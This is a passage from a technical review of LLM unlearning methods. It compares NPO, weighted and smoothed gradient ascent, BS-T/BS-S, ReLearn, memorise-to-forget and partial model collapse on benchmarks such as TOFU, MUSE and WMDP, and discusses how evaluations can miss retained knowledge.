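The truth ratio is less misleading here because it compares a correct paraphrase with false variants. Li and colleagues subtract it from one and set negative results to zero. On the language question, this score fell from 0.63 to 0.34, which means that the false variants' average probability, adjusted for length, rose from 37% to 66% of the correct paraphrase's. The model still favoured the true statement, so the score would mislead only someone who treats any fall as success. Interpreting the 0.34 requires the retrained model's score on the same question.

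The zero for gradient ascent has a different cause. The false variants had become at least as probable as the correct paraphrase, which can easily happen when a model gives almost no probability to any sensible sentence. After gradient ascent, an 8-billion-parameter model also answered "always" when asked who wrote *Norwegian Wood* and which city has the Acropolis. Scores on retained questions would reveal this immediately, so the forget-set scores are misleading only when read alone.

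Li and colleagues' results show the same problem across the Harry Potter part of MUSE. Ascent with a retain loss scored zero on both word-for-word recall of the forgotten books and factual questions about them, while a retrained model scored 0.145 and 0.303. On questions about material meant to be retained, the unlearned model scored 0.004 and the retrained model 0.687. The unlearned model's lower forget scores therefore reflected damage that retraining did not cause.

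### How much of the content is a guess?

The weakest premise in Li and colleagues' argument is that the likely alternatives to the memorised sentence are paraphrases, because often they are not. In the earlier example, the probabilities could instead be 0.74 for the memorised sentence, 0.04 for paraphrases and 0.22 for sentences naming other languages. Removing the memorised sentence would then cut the chance of naming English from 0.78 to 0.15, so the update would remove most of the content along with the wording.

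How much an answer can be reworded without changing its content depends on the question. TOFU's answers are full sentences, which can be reworded in many ways, but when an answer is a single name, number or "yes", most alternatives are different answers. In the one-word answers that Razin and colleagues studied, one model shifted from "Yes" to other forms of "yes", and another shifted from "No" to "Yes". Li and colleagues attribute the similarity of likely answers to generalisation from pretraining, but a model cannot have learned about TOFU's invented authors in pretraining, so the content of its answers about them must come from fine-tuning or guesswork.

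Guesswork is a real possibility in the paper's main example. A model that has never heard of Hsiao Yun-Hwa could reasonably guess that she writes in English, particularly when the question is in English. The answer alone therefore does not show that the model remembers her. Several of the paper's other examples have a more obvious problem:

- One question mentions that an author grew up in Taipei, and the paper counts the reappearance of Taipei in the answer as retained content.
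- Another gives Baghdad as an author's birthplace, and the answer repeats it.
- A third asks for a summary of a book about modern diets and global health, and the answer says that the book covers the health effects of modern diets.

A question about the invented author Xin Lee Williams is a better example. It asks for a book with the same theme as "The Town That Drowned", and the NPO model replies with "The Village That Vanished", the title in the answer it was trained to forget. That title does not appear in the question and would be hard to guess exactly. The reply still scored only 0.36 on ROUGE-L.

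Retrained models show how much overlap to expect without any memory of the data. On questions about the forgotten news articles in MUSE, Li and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.644 for the original model, 0.317 for the retrained one and 0.329 for NPO with a retain loss. The retrained model never trained on the articles, yet its overlap is nearly half that of the original. Some of that overlap comes from correct guesses or facts learned elsewhere, and some from ordinary words that any two answers might share.

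Li and colleagues state a stricter goal than equivalence with retraining. They want a model to give low probability to the forgotten answers and to rephrasings of them, but a retrained model may give some of those rephrasings an ordinary probability. Under that goal, a correct guess counts as a failure. This can be sensible for dangerous instructions, which a developer wants to block wherever the model learned them. For data removal, only the probability above what a retrained model would give matters. If the aim is to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted passage word for word, an answer in different words may be enough.

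The comparison with retraining in the band experiment is therefore better evidence than the individual examples. The judge in that experiment found NPO's answers considerably closer to the originals than the retrained model's answers were. On TOFU's 10% task, however, NPO with a retain loss came within 0.01 of the retrained model on a composite of four automatic forgetting scores, at all three model sizes tested. If the runs in the two comparisons were similar, the composite did not detect content that retraining would have removed.

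### What a better test must measure

A test for spurious unlearning should check whether an answer makes sense and whether it states the forgotten fact in any wording. It should then compare the results with a retrained model's on the same question. If a retrained model names English in 60% of its answers and the unlearned model does so in 85%, the 25-point excess is evidence of remaining influence. These rates should be measured over many sampled answers, because greedy decoding, which Li and colleagues call the stricter test, produces only one answer per question and can miss a leaking answer that would appear in, say, a third of samples.

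Testing a model on one fact at a time can miss information it retains through related facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that information can persist this way after a method has removed the fact itself. For example, a model that no longer outputs an author's birthplace might still generate a description of her childhood in that city.

The format of the questions also matters, and neither multiple-choice nor free-answer questions are enough alone. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice benchmarks such as WMDP may hide what an unlearned model writes when it answers freely. Free answers can also hide what a model still knows. Gu and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" often refused in free answers but kept much of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

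A test can also give a model the knowledge it is meant to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) therefore proposes "minimal information injection", the principle that an evaluation should give the model as little new information as possible. By that standard, the questions mentioning Taipei and Baghdad are poor tests of whether a model remembers those cities. Researchers can check the scores by applying them to models that have the target knowledge and models that don't. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) describes such a check in OpenUnlearning, a framework that combines the main benchmarks, and calls the property being checked "faithfulness".

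Even forget quality can be falsely reassuring, because it compares the unlearned and retrained models only across the whole set of questions. Swapping the ratios of any two questions would not change the score, so a model could retain one author's details, do unusually badly on questions about another, and still match the retrained model overall.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues report that supposedly forgotten information was easy to recover despite very high forget-quality scores. They report the same result in a November 2026 Microsoft Research post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* The study did not test plain gradient ascent, and one of its methods, RMU, redirects a model's internal representations instead of using ascent. The recovery tests used only TOFU's 1% task, where a high forget quality is weak evidence of a match.

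Gupta and colleagues also found some support for using word overlap. In their tests, a language-model judge's ratings correlated closely with ROUGE-L, and few answers had both a high leakage rating and low overlap. One person who checked ten answers without seeing the scores agreed with the judge on seven. Overlap can therefore detect much of the leakage when a model returns to roughly the original wording, but it is least reliable for the rephrased answers that define spurious unlearning.

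In spurious unlearning, the content still appears in reply to an ordinary question. Information that takes special effort to recover is a separate problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons in publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous computer-security knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such a model could pass a careful test of its ordinary answers, paraphrases included, and still contain what its developer wanted to delete.

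## Methods that limit, redirect or replace the ascent

Gradient ascent keeps lowering the target's probability after the target has become unlikely, and it does not specify where the lost probability should go. Some remedies weaken the updates as the model forgets. Others train the model on a replacement answer, or lower the probability of the likely alternatives together with that of the target. A few use no ascent steps.

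### NPO: a push that fades

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from DPO. A forget set contains only answers to reject, so they deleted the preferred answer from DPO's loss. Let R be an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss for that answer is

(2/β) log(1 + R^β),

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the quantity that gradient ascent minimises has no lower limit. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

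W = 2R^β / (1 + R^β).

At the start R is 1, so W is 1 and NPO's first step is the same as an ascent step. As the answer becomes less likely, W falls towards zero.

The constant β controls how soon this happens. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO reduces to gradient ascent as β approaches zero. When β is very small, R^β is close to 1 + β log R, so the loss is close to (2/β) log 2 + log R. The first term is a constant, and log R differs from the answer's log-probability only by another constant, so minimising the loss minimises that log-probability, as gradient ascent does.

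A simple case shows how much the weight slows the process. Suppose an answer is already unlikely, and its log-probability falls at rate 1 under gradient ascent and at rate W under NPO. A fall of u takes gradient ascent u units of time and takes NPO

½[u + (e^(βu) − 1)/β].

| Fall in log-probability | W with β = 0.01 | W with β = 0.1 | Time, gradient ascent | Time, NPO with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
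| 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 30 | 110 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 50 | 760 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.0001 | 100 | 110,000 |

For long runs the exponential term dominates, so the fall grows only with the logarithm of time. Zhang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression the model's distance from its starting point likewise grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while under gradient ascent it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their proof assumes that the forgotten examples barely overlap and do not outnumber the parameters.

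The drift therefore slows but never stops, and a long enough run would still take the model arbitrarily far away. The theorem also covers only how far the parameters move, and a slow drift can still damage retained behaviour or fail to reach the retrained model.

NPO clearly improved unlearning results on TOFU in 2024. Three versions reached nearly perfect forget quality on the 1% task. Only NPO methods passed the 0.05 threshold on the 5% task, and only NPO with a retain loss passed it on the 10% task while preserving most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues then extended the benchmark to remove larger shares of the authors. NPO with a retain loss passed the threshold at 20% and 30%, but its forget quality was only about 0.001 at 50%. Giving the retain loss five times the weight of the NPO term fixed the 50% case, and a weight of 12 worked even at 90%, with utility above 0.55 in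 both cases.

The retain loss protected utility, and on the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved forget quality. Raising the weight further to 5 reduced forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while the NPO term removes particular facts. The unlearned model would then resemble a retrained model, which answers in fluent sentences with the wrong names.

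Other researchers have had worse results with NPO. When Xu and colleagues applied it with a retain loss to Llama-2-7B-chat on the 10% task, the model kept only 54% of the knowledge it should have retained. GPT-4o rated the fluency of its answers to the forgotten questions at 1.25 out of 5.

### Weighting each token separately

NPO gives a whole answer a single weight, although some of its tokens may be almost forgotten while others are still likely. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues proposed in their work on the G-effect, instead multiplies each token's log-probability by p^α, where p is the token's current probability. If the program treats this weight as a constant during each step, the push on the token's logit becomes

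p^α(1 − p).

At p = 0.01, plain ascent pushes with a strength of 0.99, while WGA pushes with a strength of 0.62 if α is 0.1 and 0.0099 if α is 1. Setting α to 1 exactly cancels the factor 1/p that Wang and colleagues blame for the damage.

Li and colleagues compared WGA with other methods on TOFU's 10% task, using a retain loss in every run and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They measured utility and forgetting with composite scores, and a higher forgetting score means more forgetting.

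| Method | Forgetting, 1B / 3B / 8B | Utility, 1B / 3B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.52 / 0.55 |
| WGA | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.66 / 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.58 / 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.66 / 0.70 |

WGA preserved much more utility than gradient difference but produced slightly less forgetting. NPO produced more forgetting than either and matched WGA's utility on the two larger models. After WGA, the smallest model still output "English" when asked which language the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in.

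### Why a weaker push need not stop squeezing

Multiplying an update by a weight changes its length but not its direction. When a single token is being forgotten in a single context and the steps are very small, plain ascent, NPO and WGA therefore take the model through the same sequence of distributions at different speeds. By the time the target token has fallen to a given probability, each other token's probability has changed by the same amount under all three methods.

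NPO's shrinking gradient can still limit squeezing, because most of the concentration happens after the target has become unlikely, and a run of fixed length may end before then. But the loss does not reverse concentration that has already built up, and in the likelihood-band experiment the likely paraphrases remained likely after NPO.

The weights matter more when there are many examples. They shift training from answers the model has already forgotten to ones it still knows, and they give the retain loss more influence late in the run. Both effects reduce the damage to other behaviour, but neither determines what the model should answer instead.

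### Mixing in normal answers

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, add harmless text to the ascent. For each unwanted text, their smoothed gradient ascent (SGA) collects K − 1 "normal" texts. On TOFU these are the most similar retained examples, or a reply such as "I don't know" if none is similar enough. In their other experiments, GPT-4o-mini writes harmless texts on a related subject. The program then minimises

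−(1 − r(K − 1)/K) L_forget − (r/K) Σ L_normal,

where r is the smoothing rate. At r = 0 this is plain gradient ascent. A negative r makes the model learn the normal texts, but a positive r pushes them down as well.

If K is 5 and r is −4, the forget loss has a weight of 4.2 and the four normal texts have a combined weight of 3.2. The difference is always 1, so a more negative r brings the two weights closer in proportion, but the ascent always has the larger weight. SGA therefore keeps the ascent, which does not fade, and uses the normal texts to counter it.

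On TOFU's 1% task, smoothing helped some models more than others. The table shows the best forget quality SGA reached at any nonzero smoothing rate.

| Model | Plain ascent | SGA, retained examples | SGA, texts by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0068 | 0.0068 | 0.2657 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0541 | 0.4046 | 0.2657 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.0541 | 0.0971 | 0.0068 |

Changing the source of the normal texts made the worst case succeed but made another model worse than plain ascent, so a developer could not know in advance which source to use. Pang and colleagues derive a rate that makes each update as short as possible, but this rate changes during training. In practice they estimate only its sign.

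The method also does not reliably prevent catastrophic collapse. After OPT-2.7B unlearned a Harry Potter book by plain ascent, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 10⁷¹. With SGA at r = −2 it was still 671,000, far worse than the roughly 50,000 that uniform guessing would give. Llama-2-7B did better. Its perplexity rose from 9.0 to 47.3 after plain ascent, but only to 11.5 with SGA at r = −0.4. On MUSE's news articles, SGA raised the score for retained knowledge from 0 to 1.9, compared with 55.2 for the original model. Pang and colleagues count this as meeting the benchmark's criterion because the score is above zero.

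### Pushing down the likely alternatives

If probability moves to outputs the model already favours, an obvious response is to lower the probability of those outputs too. Li and colleagues do this with one method for tokens and another for whole answers.

The token version, BS-T, replaces the single target token with a mixture. Let π be the model's probabilities at some position. Let q be the same probabilities restricted to the k most likely tokens and rescaled to add up to one. The mixture gives weight λ to q and 1 − λ to the target y:

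t = λq + (1 − λ)e_y,

where e_y is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The program minimises Σ t_i log π_i while treating t as fixed.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is t − π, compared with e_y − π for plain ascent, so the BS-T gradient is larger by λq for any token other than the target. Li and colleagues print this difference with the correct sign, but the gradients printed beside it, π − t and π − e_y, have the opposite sign and would give −λq.

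The correct sign means that BS-T reduces the rise in the likely tokens' logits. It rarely turns the rise into a fall. Let P be the total probability of the k most likely tokens. A step of size s changes the logit of each of these tokens, apart from the target, by

s·π_i(1 − λ/P).

This is still positive unless λ is greater than P. In tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, the best λ was 0.2, while the ten most likely tokens often have nearly all the probability.

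Rearranging the gradient gives a more surprising result:

t − π = (1 − λ)(e_y − π) + λ(q − π).

The first part is gradient ascent with a smaller step. The second part moves probability from the top k tokens to the rest. When P is close to 1, q is nearly equal to π, so the second part almost vanishes and BS-T is close to gradient ascent with a smaller step.

In the four-token example, tokens A to D have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. If D is the target, k = 3 and λ = 0.2, a step with s = 1 raises A to 0.785, whereas plain ascent raises it to 0.803. Plain ascent with a step about 20% shorter would also give 0.785, so the squeeze is smaller only because the whole update is smaller.

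This may explain why changing k from 5 to 50 made little difference. If the top five tokens already have nearly all the probability, adding more hardly changes q. The derivation does not explain why BS-T scored much higher than gradient difference, 0.63 against 0.50, on the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility for the largest model. The second part of the gradient could matter more once training has flattened the distribution. Li and colleagues also tried up to 25 combinations of λ and k for BS-T but only seven retain weights for gradient difference, so BS-T had more chances to score well.

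BS-S, the version for whole answers, is a more direct remedy. For each forgotten question, the program samples several answers from the model and minimises

(1 − λ)L(original answers) + λL(sampled answers),

where L can be the loss from gradient ascent, NPO, WGA or BS-T. A paraphrase that becomes likely can now turn up among the samples and become a target. The program can draw the samples once before training or redraw them as the model changes. Redrawing should work better against squeezing, because it finds new favourites as they form.

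Using BS-T as the underlying loss, BS-S had the best combined score on every TOFU task and model size that Li and colleagues tested.

| Forgotten share | Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | NPO | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| | BS-T | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| | BS-S | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| | Retrained model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5% | NPO | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| | BS-T | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
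| | BS-S | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Retrained model | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 1% | NPO | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| | BS-T | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | BS-S | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| | Retrained model | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

BS-T scored about the same as NPO, and BS-S scored 0.01 to 0.07 higher. The sampled answers contributed little to this gain on the 10% task with the 8-billion-parameter model, the only one where Li and colleagues varied the underlying loss. Adding sampled answers there raised the score by 0.02 for gradient ascent and WGA, by 0.01 for BS-T, and not at all for NPO.

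The difference was larger on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

| Method | Biology | Computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

All the methods brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance, but BS-S lowered general knowledge scores by 4 points, compared with 14 for NPO. RMU, which uses no ascent, did about as well as BS-S.

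Measurements during training support the claim that the new losses counter the shift of probability to likely answers. Under both BS-T and BS-S, the log-probability of the likely band fell steadily along with the target's, whereas NPO had kept it high. Because probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability went to answers that were previously less likely, and those can be bad. Asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-T model gave a fluent but false answer, "the Taiwanese dialect", and the BS-S model produced a long sentence ending in "win linguistic language".

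BS-S also takes more time and memory. With more than five samples per question, training no longer fitted on one 80-gigabyte processor. Both methods are sensitive to λ, and Li and colleagues say it usually needs tuning for each model and dataset.

### Training on harmless answers

ReLearn, a method from Xu and colleagues, specifies which answers should gain the probability that the forgotten answers lose. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites each forgotten question in four ways: by rephrasing it, adding context, adding noise and changing its logical form. It then writes a relevant but vague answer to each version. If someone asks how fans can contact an invented person, for example, the new answer might mention "conventional electronic communication channels" but give no address. The answers are then checked for private details, and any that fail are rewritten.

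The program trains the model in the ordinary way on these answers, on sentence-completion exercises made from them and on general questions. It adds a retain loss and a KL penalty on the retain set. Raising the probability of the new answer lowers that of the old one, and no term pushes any output down directly.

In the single-softmax model, training towards a replacement token reverses the squeeze. An ordinary step towards one token lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the logit of the most likely one falls most. Suppose A, at 0.70, is the memorised token and C, at 0.09, is the replacement. A step with s = 1 lowers A to 0.47 and raises C to 0.30, while B and D gain slightly. The push on C shrinks as C becomes more likely, so training levels off on its own.

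Xu and colleagues compared ReLearn with gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with a retain loss, on Llama-2-7B-chat. They used KnowUnDo, a set of questions about invented private details, and the 10% task from TOFU. They counted an answer as forgotten if it contained few of the key names and details or if another model classified it as contradicting the original.

| Method | KnowUnDo: forgotten / retained | Fluency | TOFU: forgotten / retained | Fluency |
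|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% / 6% | 1.01 | 100% / 22% | 1.03 |
| NPO | 99% / 45% | 1.12 | 100% / 54% | 1.25 |
| ReLearn | 88% / 74% | 4.94 | 81% / 98% | 4.76 |

GPT-4o again rated fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, this time for answers to the forgotten questions. The forgetting test counts nonsense as forgotten, which explains gradient ascent's perfect scores on it. ReLearn preserved far more, but 12% to 19% of its answers still failed the forgetting test.

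Like a model trained to say "I don't know", a model trained to give vague answers may still contain the original fact. The comparison also lacks a retrained model, which would show how vague the answers should be. Another drawback is that a second language model must read the private material to write the replacements. For KnowUnDo, this took about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens. Writing the data and training the model took four hours in total.

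### Making the target likely first

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, which also tested a remedy for squeezing that they call "extend". After this fine-tuning, DPO pushes down answers that the model considers likely.

In the four-token example, suppose such fine-tuning raises D's probability from 0.01 to 0.40 and leaves the relative odds of the other tokens unchanged. Pushing D down with s = 1 then raises B by 6% and leaves C almost unchanged. Without this fine-tuning, the same step cuts B by 30% and C by 38%.

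Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT and Claude compare answers from models trained with and without the extension. Before DPO, the extended model won slightly less than half of the comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won about 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

These win rates measure answer quality after preference training, and the extension is less useful for unlearning. Memorised text is already likely at the start, and raising its probability again after ascent would undo the forgetting. If the unwanted output is dangerous and the model rarely produces it, the extension would first have to train the model to produce it.

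### Memorise, then move the other way

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, train a model to memorise the forget set even better. A KL penalty keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. The program then moves the original parameters in the opposite direction:

θ_forget = θ_original − α(θ_memorised − θ_original).

This is the subtraction method of Ilharco and colleagues, with the KL penalty added to the training of the copy. The penalty should keep changes that affect retained behaviour out of the parameter difference, so that subtracting the difference leaves that behaviour unchanged. This works only if the model's outputs respond almost linearly to the change in parameters.

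The method is related to gradient ascent. If the memorising stage were a single plain gradient step on the forget set, subtracting the change would be exactly an ascent step. Over many steps the two methods diverge, because the memorising loss cannot fall below zero and its gradient shrinks as the model learns the text, which limits the change to be subtracted.

With one parameter, as in the earlier model, training gives θ = 1. Memorising the forgotten example, without the KL penalty, moves θ towards 2, where it stops instead of accelerating towards infinity. The final value is then 1 − α, and α = 1 gives 0, the retrained model's value. But in the variant where the retrained model has θ = 0.5, the right choice is α = 0.5, so the developer has to guess α instead of the stopping time.

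Huang and colleagues also prove that ordinary training avoids collapse under certain conditions, but their theorem concerns the training of the memorising model. The model a developer would use lies on the opposite side of the original model from the memorising one, where no training took place.

The best version on TOFU averages the forget models from successive stages of training. With Llama-2-7B, it reached a forget quality of 0.068, just above the 0.05 threshold, compared with 0.014 for gradient ascent and 0.007 for NPO. Increasing α from 4 to 8 in the basic version reduced forget quality from 0.063 to 0.032, which is consistent with overshooting.

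The results on MUSE's news articles are better evidence that the method protects retained knowledge.

| Model | Word-for-word recall of forgotten text | Knowledge of forgotten text | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Memorise-to-forget, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Memorise-to-forget, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
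| Memorise-to-forget, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |

Retained knowledge hardly changed, even when almost nothing remained of the forgotten articles. Huang and colleagues treat lower scores on the forgotten text as better, so they favour α = 4. For data removal, α = 1 or 2 comes much closer to the retrained model. No setting reached the benchmark's target range for privacy leakage, which measures how easily an attacker can tell that the articles were in the training data.

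### Using distribution collapse deliberately

Partial model collapse, which Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, propose, deliberately narrows the model's answers to the forgotten questions. In each round the program does the following:

1. It samples several answers to each forgotten question from the current model.
2. It scores each sample by how little its wording overlaps with the answer the model gave before unlearning.
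3. It picks one sample at random, favouring higher scores.
4. It trains the model on that sample in the ordinary way, along with a retain loss.

Suppose 4% of a model's answers avoid the private fact, and the program samples two answers and keeps the better one. If training reproduces the selected answers exactly, the share of safe answers rises to 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. Further rounds raise it to 15%, 28%, 48%, 73%, 93% and 99%. If the share had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero.

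The main theorem generalises this calculation. If the best-scoring answers start with nonzero probability, the average score approaches its maximum and the variation in scores disappears. Many different answers can share the top score, so the answers themselves may still vary. Despite the method's name, selection drives the change. The theorem assumes no sampling error, which is a large part of what causes model collapse in the sense of Shumailov and colleagues.

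Scholten and colleagues stress that the true private answers do not appear in the training loss. This is weaker protection than it sounds, because the scoring uses the model's original answers, which on TOFU often reproduce the private answers almost word for word.

They tested the method on TOFU's 10% task with Phi-1.5, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trying 100 settings for every method. It balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO or NPO, although they did not run DPO or NPO on Gemma. They measured forgetting by word overlap, which the method also uses as its training signal, so the comparison favours the method. This measure also counts any answer in different words as forgetting, even a paraphrase.

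In two further tests, Scholten and colleagues found side effects of lowering the probability of target answers. They first turned 84 forgotten questions into multiple-choice form, with a rephrased correct answer among the options. After NPO, the correct answer was often the least likely option, so an attacker could find it by choosing the option with the lowest probability. The second test used unrelated Wikipedia text. Tokens that also occurred in the forget set had a probability 0.12 lower on average after NPO than in a model that had never seen that set. Partial model collapse showed neither effect.

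The old answers were also harder to extract by drawing 100 samples per question or by making the model continue from "The answer is:". A model trained to say "I don't know" leaked much more when made to continue from that phrase. Scholten and colleagues leave resistance to retraining for future work.

Scholten and colleagues report that the models usually replace the private answers with invented facts, gibberish or general refusals such as "The answer is not available". The scoring rewards only a difference in wording, so it treats all of these as equally good. A score that also measured fluency or honesty might steer the model towards refusals, but Scholten and colleagues did not test one.

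Training is slower than with the other methods because the model must generate new answers in every round. Utility also drops considerably when the distribution collapses, then recovers, so a developer who stopped at the first sign of damage would end the run before the recovery.

### Comparing the methods

The published scores are not a reliable way to rank these methods, because results for the same method differ so much between experiments. On TOFU's 1% task, NPO with a retain loss had nearly perfect forget quality in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but scored only 0.003 in Pang and colleagues' experiments, although both used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Zhang and colleagues reported each method at its best point, while Huang and colleagues reported the end of the run. The table is therefore best read one row at a time.

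| Method | Cause it addresses | Data needed | Main evidence | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | A push that does not fade | Forget set and original model; usually a retain set | Passed TOFU's forgetting threshold on the 10% task in 2024 | Can leave paraphrases likely; results vary widely |
| WGA | A strong push on tokens already forgotten | Forget set; usually a retain set | More utility than gradient difference on TOFU | Forgets less than NPO |
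| SGA | Ascent without a counterweight | Forget set and similar harmless texts | Better forget quality on some models | Can still collapse; depends on the choice of texts |
| BS-T | Probability moving to likely tokens | Forget and retain sets | Level with NPO on TOFU, better general knowledge on WMDP | Often close to ascent with a smaller step |
| BS-S | Probability moving to likely answers | The same, plus sampled answers | 0.01 to 0.07 above NPO on TOFU | Some garbled answers; more time and memory |
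| ReLearn | No destination for the lost probability | Forget, retain and general data, plus written replacements | Retained 98% on TOFU, against 54% for NPO | 12% to 19% not forgotten; may only hide the fact |
| Extend | Targets that start out unlikely | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Won 60% to 69% of comparisons after four passes of DPO | Strengthens the unwanted answer first |
| Memorise-to-forget | Ascent without an end point | Forget and retain sets | Kept retained knowledge on MUSE | The right α is unknown |
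| Partial model collapse | Pushing down fixed targets | Forgotten questions, retain set and sampled answers | Less leakage under repeated sampling | Invented facts and gibberish; slower training |
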